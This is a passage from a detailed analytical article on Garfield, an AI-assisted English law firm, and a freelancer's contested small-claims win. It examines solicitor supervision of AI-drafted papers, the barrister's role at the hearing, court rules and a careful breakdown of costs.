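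Birss interpreted the statutory phrase "conduct of litigation" as the set of tasks, and the person who "carries on" that conduct as the one who directs, controls and takes responsibility for them. An unauthorised person may therefore do the tasks for a solicitor if the solicitor keeps real control. Coupland (2026) confirmed in May that there would be no further appeal in *Mazur*.

The court did not give a complete list of the tasks, but it did give some guidance, which Field Court Chambers' *Mazur overturned, to much relief* (2026) summarises. The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* describes the category as narrow and limited to formal steps. Applied to the system's work for Taquidir, this gives roughly the following result:

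| Work | Is it conduct of litigation? |
|---|---|
| Sending the letter before claim | Almost certainly not, because no proceedings have begun |
| Issuing the claim | Yes |
| Filing the answer to the counterclaim | Yes |
| Filing the directions questionnaire | Probably |
| Preparing the witness statements | Almost certainly not, because this is gathering evidence |
| Compiling the trial bundle | Probably not |
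| Instructing the barrister | Almost certainly not |

Garfield's licence was therefore needed for only two or three of these steps. An unregulated software company could lawfully have drafted the letter and assembled the bundle, and Taquidir could have filed the court documents herself.

### Who conducted Taquidir's claim

Under the Court of Appeal's test, Young was conducting the claim if he read each court document and decided whether to release it. The system did the tasks, but he controlled and was responsible for them.

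If Young had moved to checking only a sample of the work, he would have had to rely on his control of the process as a whole. The SRA's guidance for law firms, *Effective supervision*, similarly allows a solicitor to direct human staff through a standard process, as long as staff must refer anything unusual to a supervisor. Garfield's expert system is a standard process, but the founders have not explained what makes it refer a claim to Young.

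The guidance has only a short passage on AI, which calls for "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" and requires an authorised individual to keep ultimate responsibility. It does not require a human to read every document. The SRA (2026) announced the revised guidance on 12 June, four weeks after the hearing, so it could not have shaped the work on Taquidir's case. The regulator says, however, that the guidance sets no new standards.

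Taquidir may also have conducted the claim herself and used Garfield as a tool. Some of the reporting suggests this. Computer Weekly describes her as able to "prepare and issue court proceedings", and Young calls her "Garfield's user" on LinkedIn. Legal Futures reports both that she "instructed the firm" and that she "used Garfield".

The court's records would show the difference. A solicitor is "on the record" when the court papers name them as acting for a party. The court then sends its orders to the solicitor, and the other side's lawyers write to the solicitor instead of the client. If Garfield was on the record, it was responsible for noticing a deadline in a letter from the court. Otherwise, such letters went to Taquidir, and the system would have received their contents only if she uploaded them or the court's computers sent it the same information.

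No report states whether Garfield was on the record, but several signs suggest it was. Garfield instructed Li, and Young said its name was "all over the court papers". Young also told the American Arbitration Association that "you do have to be regulated to do what we do". A company that only sold drafting software to people running their own cases would not need to be regulated.

Garfield's charges also suggest that the firm acted as its clients' legal representative. Young said at the launch that once a claim was issued, the firm took the small fixed costs that the court rules allow. Those costs are for a legal representative's work, and a claimant acting alone cannot normally recover them.

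None of this is conclusive. Garfield tells debtors it is an AI service, so its name could have appeared throughout the papers without the firm being on the record. Legal Futures reports that Taquidir "decided not to represent herself at trial", which suggests she had once planned to. The claim form would probably settle the question, because it has a space for the name and address of the claimant's legal representative. Anyone can usually buy a copy from the court.

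Young had to answer to the SRA for the documents in either case. According to the Bristol Law Society's *Mazur*, the regulatory risk of poor supervision falls on a firm's managers and its compliance officer for legal practice (COLP). Young was both a manager and the COLP at Garfield.

### "I am not a lawyer"

Young's LinkedIn post called Garfield "an AI lawyer". The system's answer to the Law Gazette described it as an "AI legal assistant", "not able to act as a lawyer or give legal advice". Although Garfield is a law firm run by a solicitor, the answer also said that anyone who wanted legal advice should instruct a solicitor.

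The contradiction comes partly from the word "lawyer". Unlike "solicitor" and "barrister", it is not a protected title in England, so Young did not break the law by using it. However, the SRA requires a firm's publicity to be accurate and not misleading, and a reader of his post could reasonably assume that an AI lawyer gives legal advice.

Garfield has not publicly responded to the Law Gazette's column. The nearest thing to an explanation dates from the firm's launch, when its website emphasised that it would not advise on the merits of a case, according to Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. The chatbot may have been giving a broader version of the same warning.

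In practice the system does give some advice. Legal Futures reported in May 2025 that it checks users' cases for problems such as an expired time limit and then "advises whether they have a claim", and Young said that recommendations come from the system. Telling a user that she is too late to sue is legal advice in any ordinary sense. A prediction that a judge will probably believe her is advice on the merits, which the website said Garfield would not give.

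The difference hardly matters for most unpaid invoices, because the debtor has no real defence, but in Taquidir's case the merits were the main issue. A solicitor would normally have told her how strong her evidence of the oral agreement looked, and what the counterclaim might cost her, before she approved each step. Young or Li may have done so, but no account of the case mentions it. If nobody did, she approved the documents without this advice, which is an important part of a law firm's usual service.

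### The rulings on false citations

In June 2025 the High Court held in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, and that the heads of law firms and chambers must take practical steps to see that they do. The judgment covered two cases. In the first, a barrister had relied on five decisions that did not exist. In the second, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of the 45 decisions cited were invented. The client had done the research with the help of AI, and his solicitor had not checked it.

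The second case is a problem for any firm that treats the client's approval as a safeguard, because a client who can confirm what happened in a bar still cannot be expected to confirm the law.

In *Munir*, a 2026 decision on incorrect citations, the immigration tribunal warned that lawyers who fail to supervise the use of AI properly can expect a referral to the SRA, according to Slaughter and May. The tribunal was also concerned about lawyers uploading confidential documents to open AI tools.

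*Cork v Smith*, from May 2026, involved a different kind of mistake. Owens reports that letters from the law firm Pinsent Masons, drafted with AI, twice misquoted insolvency legislation. The ban on proposing case law would not have stopped that:

| Ruling | What went wrong | Would Garfield's ban prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* | Lawyers cited decisions that did not exist | Yes |
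| *Munir* | Lawyers gave the tribunal incorrect citations | Yes, if they were citations of cases |
| *Cork v Smith* | A firm misquoted legislation | No |

Garfield has to use legislation, for example to calculate interest. Its fixed rules should make it less likely to misquote the law than an LLM writing a letter from scratch, if someone entered the rules correctly and keeps them up to date.

Invented cases are a common problem, but they are relatively easy to catch. By 9 June 2026, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 1,598 decisions involving AI hallucinations, 59 of them in the UK, according to the Law Gazette. David Howorth, a director at the legal software company Avvoka, pointed out that anyone who looks for a cited rule will eventually find out whether it exists. But a reviewer could not learn from any database that an LLM had left out a condition the two parties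 agreed in a bar. The ban therefore removes the errors a reviewer could most easily have found, and he still has to find the harder ones.

### Reading everything or taking samples

The SRA's guidance lets a supervisor decide how closely to supervise work based on its risk. For standardised, low-risk work, the supervisor may need to see only a small sample, which should include work that nobody asked them to look at. For high-risk work, they might need some awareness of every file.

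Sampling works well for mistakes that repeat. If a template gives the wrong interest rate, every letter that uses it is wrong, and Young can find the mistake by reading just one of them carefully. The guidance describes a fictional firm that used an out-of-date template for more than five years because its supervising partner never sampled the work. The firm is fined £15,000. An expert system could fail in the same way if the law changed and nobody rewrote its rules.

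LLM errors are less regular, so sampling is much worse at catching them. Suppose the system sends 600 letters and an LLM names the wrong debtor in six. If Young reads a random 60 of the letters, he has a 53% chance of seeing none of the six. He might reasonably conclude that the system is working well, even though six businesses would receive demands for money they do not owe.

Someone who reads every document may get bored and, after approving 200 correct letters, not look very hard at the next one. Garfield could sensibly check a sample of the first letters and have a solicitor read every document in a defended claim, because few claims are defended, an uncorrected mistake can lose one, and much of the text is specific to the case. This arrangement would leave the firm's costs almost unchanged for most clients.

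In October 2025 the Channel 4 programme Dispatches had Garfield and a trainee solicitor, Charlotte Jaques, each prepare a claim form and particulars for a builder who was owed £4,500. Garfield took less than ten minutes and Jaques four hours. Her supervisor, Zainab Zaeem, compared the documents without knowing who had written which.

Zaeem preferred the trainee's documents because they contained more information. She called Garfield's "a good attempt", but thought the judge "would have to ask quite a few questions". The comparison involved only one claim and one assessor, who may have recognised her own firm's house style. It is unclear whether Young reviewed Garfield's version first.

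She criticised the documents for lacking detail, and a reviewer who looked only for mistakes could have approved them. To notice the gaps, Young would have had to ask what else the builder knew, which is presumably part of what Jaques did for four hours.

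## The hearing and the barrister

At the hearing, the judge can ask about any gaps in the claimant's papers. On the small claims track, the claimant can answer these questions herself or choose a lawyer or almost anyone else to answer for her.

### Who may speak for a claimant

Under the Ministry of Justice's practice direction for small claims, a "lawyer" is a barrister, a solicitor, a legal executive who works for a solicitor, or someone else with authority to argue or conduct cases. A "lay representative" is anyone else. Halton Trading Standards (2026), part of a local council in north-west England, suggests using a spouse, a relative, a friend or an adviser as a lay representative. It warns that some lay representatives charge, and that the client must bear that cost even if she wins.

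| Who presents the case | Must the claimant be there? |
|---|---|
| The claimant | Yes, unless she gives seven days' notice asking the judge to decide from her papers |
| A lawyer | No |
| A lay representative | Yes, unless the court agrees otherwise |

A claimant can also bring a "McKenzie friend", who sits with her and advises her quietly but does not address the judge.

Taquidir therefore did not need a barrister. Young, a litigator for 25 years, could have argued her case, or Long, the physicist, could have done so as a lay representative if Taquidir attended the hearing. If the hospitality business was a company, it did not need a barrister either, because it could have sent an employee.

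Garfield's system could not argue the case at the hearing. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only authorised or exempt persons may address a court, and the exception for small claims also covers only persons. Young argued after the *Mazur* ruling that software is not a person, so the system cannot be a lay representative either.

Taquidir could still have read out a speech the system had written, though it would not have helped her much when the judge asked a question. The hosts of The Geek in Review discussed a man in New York who went further. He got very nervous when speaking, so he played the appeal judges a video of an AI avatar making his argument, and the court stopped it. One host felt sorry for him and thought the video "no worse than reading a script".

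Young told the hosts that he was not enthusiastic about AI advocacy except in "tiny claims", a term he did not define. He thinks people should have a person representing them in court, partly because clients sometimes need "a shoulder to cry on".

He had designed the product to stop at what he called the "doorstep" of the trial. In the version he described in May 2025, users then attended the trial alone. Later that year, he told Litigating AI that Garfield would "in due course" let users send a junior barrister.

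### How Li got the case

Taquidir decided not to present the case herself. According to Legal Futures, Young then asked the clerks at One Essex Court for the names of some junior barristers. He knew the clerks, who manage barristers' diaries and negotiate their fees, from his years as a litigator in the City of London. Taquidir picked Dominic Li from the list, and Garfield instructed him.

Nobody has said why she changed her mind or exactly when. The business had a barrister. If she had gone alone, she would have had to question its witnesses and answer his closing arguments herself, which many people would find frightening in a £7,000 case.

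According to One Essex Court, Li was a first-year tenant, meaning he had recently finished his training and joined the chambers as a permanent member. The chambers is a leading set for commercial disputes, and its barristers usually argue over much larger sums. Young said that so much courtroom practice was valuable at that stage of a career, which may help explain why a barrister from such a set took a small claim.

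This part of the service depended on Young's contacts. The public accounts do not show that the system helped find a barrister, or that other users could expect the same introduction.

### Was Taquidir in court?

No published account mentions Taquidir attending the hearing or giving evidence. She chose not to represent herself, but a claimant with a barrister can still be a witness. She didn't have to be there, because the Court of Appeal held in *Owen v Black Horse* (2023) that a party to a small claim "attends" the hearing if her lawyer does.

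One Essex Court writes that the parties "advanced conflicting accounts", but they could have done that in their witness statements. Taquidir's published remarks are about the debt, the stress and the counterclaim, which she said "was intended to intimidate me", but they don't describe the hearing.

She probably attended and gave evidence. The claim depended on a conversation in a bar, apparently one in which she took part, and a judge can give little weight to the statement of a witness who does not attend to be questioned. A barrister would have presented the case without her only if very confident or very short of options. This is only an inference from the kind of dispute, and the judgment or the court's recording would show whether it is right.

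### Three hours at Wandsworth

Young has never made small claims trials sound impressive. He told Litigating AI that "trial" was "a very grandiose word" for an hour's informal hearing in front of a district judge, and he told the American Arbitration Association much the same. In his LinkedIn post about Taquidir's win, which Bar and Bench quote, he stressed how different this one was:

| | The hearing Young calls typical | The hearing on 14 May 2026 |
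|---|---|---|
| Length | One hour | Three hours |
| Advocates | Often none | A barrister on each side |
| Witnesses | Often just the two parties | Seven, according to the Telegraph |
| Cross-examination | Brief, if any | "Extensive", according to Young |
| Decision | At the end of the hearing | Reserved |

Under the practice direction, the judge may question the witnesses herself before anyone else does and may limit cross-examination to a fixed time or a single subject. Judges often take over the questioning when neither side has a lawyer. If Young's description is right, this judge left much of the questioning to the barristers.

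A three-hour hearing is long for a small claim but not extraordinary. According to *The tracks*, a Child Poverty Action Group guide for debt advisers, the court doesn't usually allow more than a day, and a case that needs longer may not suit the small claims track.

The judge may have reserved judgment because she found the case difficult, or simply because she ran out of time to give her reasons. Three hours is about the length of a court's morning or afternoon.

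The claimant's witnesses usually give evidence first, then the defendant's, and then each barrister makes a closing speech. Nobody has published what any witness said or what either barrister asked.

### Questioning a witness about a conversation

In cross-examination, a barrister often gets a witness to agree to several small facts that make his account hard to believe, but rarely gets him to admit that he lied.

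In the invented dispute, Tom Rennie of Bistro Nine says he agreed to pay Priya Alder a fee only if the chef stayed three months. The chef started on 3 July. On 10 July Rennie texted Alder: "Ana's brilliant. I'll sort you out Friday." Alder's barrister wants the judge to conclude from this text that Rennie was about to pay, and therefore that there was no three-month condition.

If Alder were representing herself, she might read out the text and demand an explanation. Rennie could then say that he meant to buy her a drink, or that he was talking about another bill. Her barrister would try to rule out those answers before mentioning the text. He might ask Rennie these questions, in this order:

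1. Was the three-month condition important to you?
2. So you did not expect to pay anything before October?
3. Did you owe Ms Alder any other money in July?
4. Had you promised her anything else?

If Rennie answers yes, yes, no and no, the barrister shows him the text and asks what he was going to sort out on Friday. Rennie may still have an answer, but he will be inventing it in front of the judge or contradicting what he just said. If Rennie says at question 3 that he owed Alder for a staff handbook, the barrister has to change his plan and may leave the text for his closing speech.

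An LLM could probably have suggested those four questions from the papers. Deciding within a second or two whether to follow up an unexpected answer is harder. Software may be able to do that too, but it can't speak in the courtroom.

The barrister also has to put Alder's version to Rennie so that he can answer it. In *TUI v Griffiths* (2023), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a party should normally challenge a witness on any important point it will ask the judge to reject. A small claims judge can relax this rule, but a claimant who has never heard of it may skip the most important question.

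Alder's barrister must also protect Alder's witnesses. Once Bistro Nine's barrister has exposed the LLM's changes to Sam Okafor's statement, Alder's barrister can question Okafor again (re-examination). The barrister might ask Okafor to forget the statement and tell the judge what he heard. If Okafor replies that Rennie offered about ten per cent for finding a chef, the barrister has saved the useful part of his evidence. A good advocate can partly repair bad drafting in this way, and anyone who sees only the result will not know about it.

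He can't fix it by rehearsing Okafor's answers, because English barristers may not coach witnesses. No one may help a witness once the questions start, either. Ashurst describe a High Court case, *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta*, in which a witness wore smart glasses connected to his phone to receive coaching during cross-examination. The opposing barrister noticed interference, and the judge rejected the witness's evidence entirely.

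The judge is supposed to test the answers mainly against the documents and each other. In a 2018 immigration appeal, *SS (Sri Lanka)*, Lord Justice Leggatt warned that a witness's manner is usually an unreliable guide to his honesty. A freelancer's nervousness or a restaurant owner's ease is therefore usually poor evidence of who is telling the truth.

### Who won the case?

Garfield has described its part in the case in two different ways. On LinkedIn, Young called the case a trial "won by an AI lawyer". In the firm's announcement, which the Law Gazette quotes, he said that AI "did not replace the judge, the barrister or the legal system". The second description is accurate. Owens's account is closer to the first, saying that the AI firm "outworked a conventionally staffed legal team in open court", although Li did all of the firm's work there.

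Some readers of Legal Cheek gave Li nearly all the credit. One attributed the win to his coming from "a top set" and his distinction in the BCL, a postgraduate law degree at Oxford. Another described it as a barrister winning a simple debt claim. They are right that the system did not ask questions or make speeches at the hearing. Foot Anstey make a similar point more mildly, calling the case "not autonomous litigation".

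The business that lost also had a barrister, so if Li's advocacy decided the case, he must have performed noticeably better than his opponent. That is possible, but no report names the opponent, and Li was in his first year of practice. A good degree is weak evidence of skill at cross-examination, which barristers learn mostly by doing it.

Young told Legal Futures that "without Garfield, this case would not have existed", because Taquidir could not afford lawyers. She has said that Garfield "made it possible" for her to pursue the claim and keep going. The timing also supports Young's view, since she and the business had made the alleged agreement some years earlier and there is no sign that she had sued before she found Garfield.

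Young is probably right that she would not have paid a solicitor, but by 2025 she could have brought the claim herself and asked a general chatbot to help her with the forms. She might have given up when the counterclaim arrived, but nobody can be sure. She said that recovering the money felt as if it "could be too stressful, expensive and time-consuming", which is less definite than Young's account.

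Even if he is right, this shows only that Garfield got her to a hearing. A friend who persuaded her to sue and paid the court fee could have done the same.

In a LinkedIn post quoted by The Independent, Li wrote that AI can now do the preparation "competently", but that "this was not a case that could be won on paper". He added that winning a contested trial still takes a human advocate in court. The first point favours Garfield, which had hired him, and the second favours advocacy, which is how he makes his living. Unlike the other commentators, he had read the papers and argued the case.

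His remark about paper is easy to test, because a claimant can try to win that way. Taquidir could have told the court a week before the hearing that she would not attend, and asked the judge to decide from the documents she had filed. The business's witnesses would then have given their version of the conversation in the bar with no one from her side to challenge them, and she would very likely have lost.

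Judges decide some small claims without a hearing. At present both sides generally have to agree to this, although the Ministry of Justice has run a pilot in which some courts could order it. In the month of Taquidir's trial, the Civil Procedure Rules Committee (2026) began consulting on new rules for such decisions. The procedure might suit a dispute about a price on an invoice, but it would not suit an argument about who promised what in a bar.

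Li was right that the case needed a hearing, but that doesn't show that his advocacy won it. A hearing also lets the judge listen to an honest witness and ask her own questions. Taquidir may have won mainly because she was telling the truth and had messages to support her, and the stronger her case was, the less credit Li or the system deserves. Young's announcement calls Taquidir "a meritorious claimant" who "had done the work".

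Mark Lewis, a lawyer at the firm Stephenson Harwood, told Computer Weekly that the result validates Garfield's platform and shows that the AI "works as it should". The result does show that a claimant can win with the system's papers, but it doesn't show how good those papers were, because a claimant with a strong case might have won with mediocre ones.

### Separating the papers, the barrister and the merits

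The best comparison would keep the facts the same and change who prepared the papers and who spoke. Researchers could write one realistic dispute, hire actors as the witnesses, and run it many times in front of different retired judges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claimant won this many of every 100 mock hearings:

| Who prepared the papers | Claimant speaks for herself | Barrister speaks for her |
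|---|---|---|
| The claimant | 50 | 65 |
| Garfield's system | 55 | 70 |
| A solicitor | 60 | 75 |

In this example, the barrister adds 15 wins and the system adds five. Without either, the claimant would still win half the time because of the merits of her case and the judge's own questions. A solicitor's papers are slightly better than the system's, so Owens would be wrong that it "outworked" the lawyers, even though claimants who used it usually won. Her opponent would need a barrister in every hearing, as the business had at Wandsworth.

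The researchers would have to repeat this with a weaker case and a stronger one. If the claimant's evidence were overwhelming, every figure in the table might be above 90, and the papers and the barrister would hardly matter.

An experiment with real cases would be more convincing than one with actors, but Garfield has too few of them. It could offer a free barrister to a random half of the users who reach a hearing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 70%, it would need about 160 hearings in each group. At most about 30 of the firm's first 600 claims were defended, so even if every defended claim went to trial, the experiment would take more than ten years. Comparing users who hired barristers with users who did not would be quicker but misleading, because people probably hire barristers for their harder cases.

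The judge's reasons would be the best evidence of who deserves credit for the result in the Wandsworth case. The Ministry of Justice's rules require a small claims judge to give reasons, so she must have explained why she preferred Taquidir's account. If she disbelieved one of the business's witnesses because he changed his story under questioning, Li deserves much of the credit. If she relied on a message in the bundle, the credit belongs to whoever put it there, who may have been Taquidir herself.

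## What the case cost

Most reports of the case put Taquidir's spending at about £400. Sellers (2026), in *She skipped the lawyer, used AI, and won her case. Now what?*, calls this her "total legal bill", and O'Sullivan (2026), in *UK freelancer recovers unpaid fee with AI in landmark case*, writes that she spent "just £400 on legal fees". Computer Weekly instead reports "around £400 in Garfield AI fees". The Lawyer Portal adds that the figure excludes disbursements, which are payments a law firm makes to others for its client, such as court fees and a barrister's fee. The £400 almost certainly covered only Garfield's fees, because the court fees alone came to twice as much.

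### What Garfield charged

Garfield charges for each stage separately and takes no share of the debt. *Garfield* (2026), its page in the app store of the accounting software company Xero, lists prices of £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a letter before claim, both before VAT. Sellers reports that filing a claim costs as little as £50.

Garfield probably charged more than £50 to file the £7,000 claim. The court rules let a winner recover a fixed sum for the legal work of issuing a claim, which is £50 for claims of up to £500 and £100 for claims above £5,000. Young told Litigating AI that Garfield sets its fee for each stage at or below the recoverable amount "wherever possible". If Garfield's lowest filing fee matches the lowest fixed sum, Taquidir would have paid up to £100.

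The letter and the claim would then account for about £110 of the £400. The other £290 would have paid for the answer to the counterclaim, the directions questionnaire, four witness statements and the bundle. Foot Anstey link the £400 only to the early letters and issuing the claim, but £400 is nearly four times the prices above for those steps, so it more likely covers all the work.

It is unclear whether the £400 includes VAT. If it doesn't, Taquidir paid another £80, which she could reclaim only if she was registered for VAT. The calculations below assume the £400 includes VAT.

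### The court fees

The total is £1,201, made up of a £455 court fee to issue the claim, a £346 court fee for the hearing and Garfield's £400. The government's *Civil court fees (EX50)* lists both court fees, and the fuller *EX50A civil and family court fees* (2025) also gives £346 for the hearing. The Lawyer Portal gives the same issue fee but puts the hearing fee at £345, which would make the total £1,200.

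These fees still applied in May 2026. govdiff's *Fees in the civil and family courts* (2026), which tracks changes to the government's page, records no update to the list between 10 July 2025 and 13 July 2026. The increases that took effect on 13 July, set out in the Ministry of Justice's *Court and tribunal fees*, changed neither fee.

The issue fee was £455. It depends on the debt plus interest, so it was the same whether Taquidir's £7,000 claim was all unpaid fees or included interest. People on low incomes can apply to have court fees reduced or waived, but there is no report that she did.

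### The barrister's fee

Nobody has published Li's fee or said who paid it. One Legal Cheek reader remarked that £400 in total would leave "a pretty low brief fee", and another suggested that Garfield itself had paid Li or had found a barrister willing to work "for peanuts".

A law firm that instructs a barrister normally passes the fee on to the client, so Taquidir probably paid it. But Garfield had a good reason to pay it, because the case brought publicity. According to The Lawyer Portal, visits to Garfield's website rose by more than 1,100% after the ruling. Garfield could hardly pay a barrister for every client, since it would have to sell 117 letters before claim to cover a fee of £877.

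That figure is a reasonable benchmark. It is the fixed sum that the Ministry of Justice sets for a barrister's work at most trials of claims between £3,000 and £10,000 on the fast track, the next track up from small claims. A barrister in his first year might accept less for the experience, while a leading commercial chambers might ask for more. The fees in this table are assumptions:

| Barrister's fee before VAT | With VAT | Total, including Garfield and the court |
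|---|---|---|
| Nothing charged to Taquidir | £0 | £1,201 |
| £400 | £480 | £1,681 |
| £877 | £1,052 | £2,253 |
| £1,500 | £1,800 | £3,001 |

If Li charged £877, Garfield's fees were less than a fifth of the total.

### What a winner can recover

Rule 27.14 lists the only costs that one party to a small claim can recover from the other. For Taquidir, the main ones were the £801 in court fees and, if Garfield was acting as her legal representative, the fixed £100 for issuing the claim. She could also ask for reasonable travel expenses and up to £95 a day for each witness who lost earnings. The rule allows nothing for drafting witness statements, making a bundle or hiring a barrister. The Lawyer Portal's general statement that a losing debtor may have to pay the claimant's legal costs is therefore misleading for a case like this one.

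The rule is meant to keep small claims affordable, according to Cripps' *Instructing solicitors for small claims*. Few people would sue over £500 if losing could mean paying £5,000 for the other side's lawyers. The rule also applied to the hospitality business, which would normally have had to pay its own solicitors and barrister even if it had won.

The main exception is for a party who behaves unreasonably. *Elizabeth Stevens on The Recovery of Costs in the Small Claims Track* (2017) discusses *Dammermann v Lanyon Bowdler*, in which the Court of Appeal adopted a test from an older case about lawyers' misconduct. Broadly, the judge asks whether there is a reasonable explanation for what the party did. Losing the case is not enough to make a party's behaviour unreasonable. Taquidir said that the counterclaim was meant to intimidate her, and a judge who agreed could have ordered the business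 to pay some of her legal fees. No report mentions such an order, and Advicenow says judges make them only very occasionally.

The late-payment legislation may offer another way to recover costs. It entitles a business creditor whose reasonable costs of recovering the debt exceed the fixed £70 to claim the difference. It is uncertain how far a claimant can use this to get back fees that rule 27.14 excludes.

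Young told Litigating AI that a successful user should recover "the majority of the fee they've paid Garfield". That is plausible when the debtor ignores the claim. The £70 easily covers a £7.50 letter, the fixed £100 covers the claim form, and the user can recover about £30 more for obtaining default judgment. Some conventional firms, including Lightfoots, price their letters in the same way (*Debt Recovery Pricing information*, 2021).

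Pricing a defended claim this way is much harder, because the fixed amount for most of the later work is zero. Taquidir could count on only £100 of her £400, or £170 with the late-payment sum.

### What she stood to gain or lose

The next table compares winning and losing under the same assumed fees. It assumes that if Taquidir won, the business paid the £7,000 and the £901 in recoverable costs. If she lost, she owed £1,500 on the counterclaim (The Lawyer Portal's unconfirmed figure) and the £80 court fee for bringing it. The table leaves out travel, lost earnings and the value of her own time.

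| Barrister's fee before VAT | If she won, she kept | If she lost, she was out of pocket by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing charged to Taquidir | £6,700 | £2,781 |
| £400 | £6,220 | £3,261 |
| £877 | £5,648 | £3,833 |
| £1,500 | £4,900 | £4,581 |

For example, with an £877 barrister she would have received £7,901 and spent £2,253, leaving £5,648. To come out ahead on average, she would have needed at least a 40% chance of winning (3,833 ÷ (3,833 + 5,648)). Without the barrister's fee, a 29% chance would have been enough.

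These figures also depend on the business being able to pay. If it refused, she could send High Court enforcement officers to seize its goods, for a further court fee that was £80 at the time of the hearing. If it was insolvent, she could have won the case and still been £2,253 worse off.

### What solicitors charge

Solicitors' published prices for the early stages vary widely. Most prices in this table exclude VAT, but JustClaim's include it and Hodge Jones & Allen's may. JustClaim is an online document service, not a firm of solicitors.

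| Provider | Letter before claim | Claim form and particulars |
|---|---|---|
| Garfield | £7.50 | From £50, probably up to £100 for £7,000 |
| JustClaim | Not compared | £99 |
| Wards' *Pricing*, undisputed debts only | £50 | £75 for the particulars |
| Hodge Jones & Allen's *Debt Recovery Pricing information for small businesses (up to £100k)* (2021) | £600 to £1,200 | £600 to £1,200 |
| Harbottle & Lewis (2025) | £1,700 to £5,500 | Not compared |

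The Lawyer Portal estimates that the letter typically costs £50 to £250, and the claim form and particulars about £2,500 in a disputed case. Some firms charge one price for several stages. Max Engel's *Court Claims* lists £2,000 plus VAT, including the letter, for a claim between £5,001 and £10,000.

Garfield advertises its service on Xero as about ten times cheaper than a traditional law firm. For these two stages, Garfield charges £107.50, slightly less than the £125 that Wards charges for a simple undisputed debt. Hodge Jones & Allen would charge at least 11 times as much as Garfield, but its fee also pays for someone to take the client's instructions and review her documents. A client might well want that person's opinion of an oral agreement.

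Solicitors usually charge by the hour once a claim is defended. Pinney Talfourd's *Debt Recovery fees* gives rates of around £250 for a solicitor and £390 for a partner, plus VAT. If a solicitor at £250 an hour spent 15 hours answering the counterclaim, interviewing four witnesses, drafting their statements and making the bundle, the work would cost £3,750. Hodge Jones & Allen's lowest price for the letter and claim, £1,200, would bring the total to £4,950, or £5,940 with VAT.

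Taquidir's costs would have totalled £7,793, including court fees and £877 for a barrister. She would have kept £108 if she had won and been £9,373 out of pocket if she had lost. The claim would have been worthwhile only with a 99% chance of winning, which no one has when they must prove a disputed oral agreement.

### Was the claim viable only because preparation was cheap?

If the alternative was a solicitor doing all the work at ordinary hourly rates, the figures support Young's claim that the case would not have existed without Garfield. Even a solicitor who took half as long would have charged much of what Taquidir could win.

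She would have saved £400 by preparing the papers herself if she lost, though, and about £300 if she won, since she could not then have claimed the fixed £100 for a lawyer's work. JustClaim would have prepared her claim form and particulars for £99, about what Garfield probably charged. The claim was therefore financially viable without Garfield if she was willing and able to do the later work, including answering the counterclaim.

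Garfield probably helped Taquidir most by saving her the time and worry of doing the work herself. Young told Litigating AI that the time saved was a bigger benefit than the low cost. Taquidir herself mentioned stress and time as well as expense. If those concerns had put her off pursuing the claim, Garfield may well be why she went ahead, but its low price is only part of the reason.

Foot Anstey expect cheaper preparation to bring more low-value claims to court, but say it is not yet clear whether this will improve access to justice or just increase the courts' workload. Cheaper preparation helps less when the claimant also needs an advocate. A barrister's £877 fee would take about two-thirds of a disputed £1,600 debt, so most people owed that much would still have to argue their own cases.

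### The firm's totals

Users have started about 600 claims on Garfield's platform, ranging from about £30 to £10,000, according to Legal Futures. The firm says it has "recovered or resolved" £500,000, which works out to roughly £830 per claim started. This is not an average recovery, because the 600 include any unfinished or abandoned claims, and "resolved" could cover a debt settled for less than the full amount.

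The totals also don't show how often Garfield's users win at trial. Young told Litigating AI that a lot of the firm's letters had led to payment, and the Law Gazette reported when the firm launched that only a "tiny minority" of small debt claims go to court. So most of the £500,000 could have come from debtors who paid without a hearing, and some of them might have paid after an ordinary reminder.

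Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many claims reached a hearing and how many of those the users won. Garfield has announced Taquidir's win but has not published either number. The 600 claims would include any that users argued alone at a hearing and lost.
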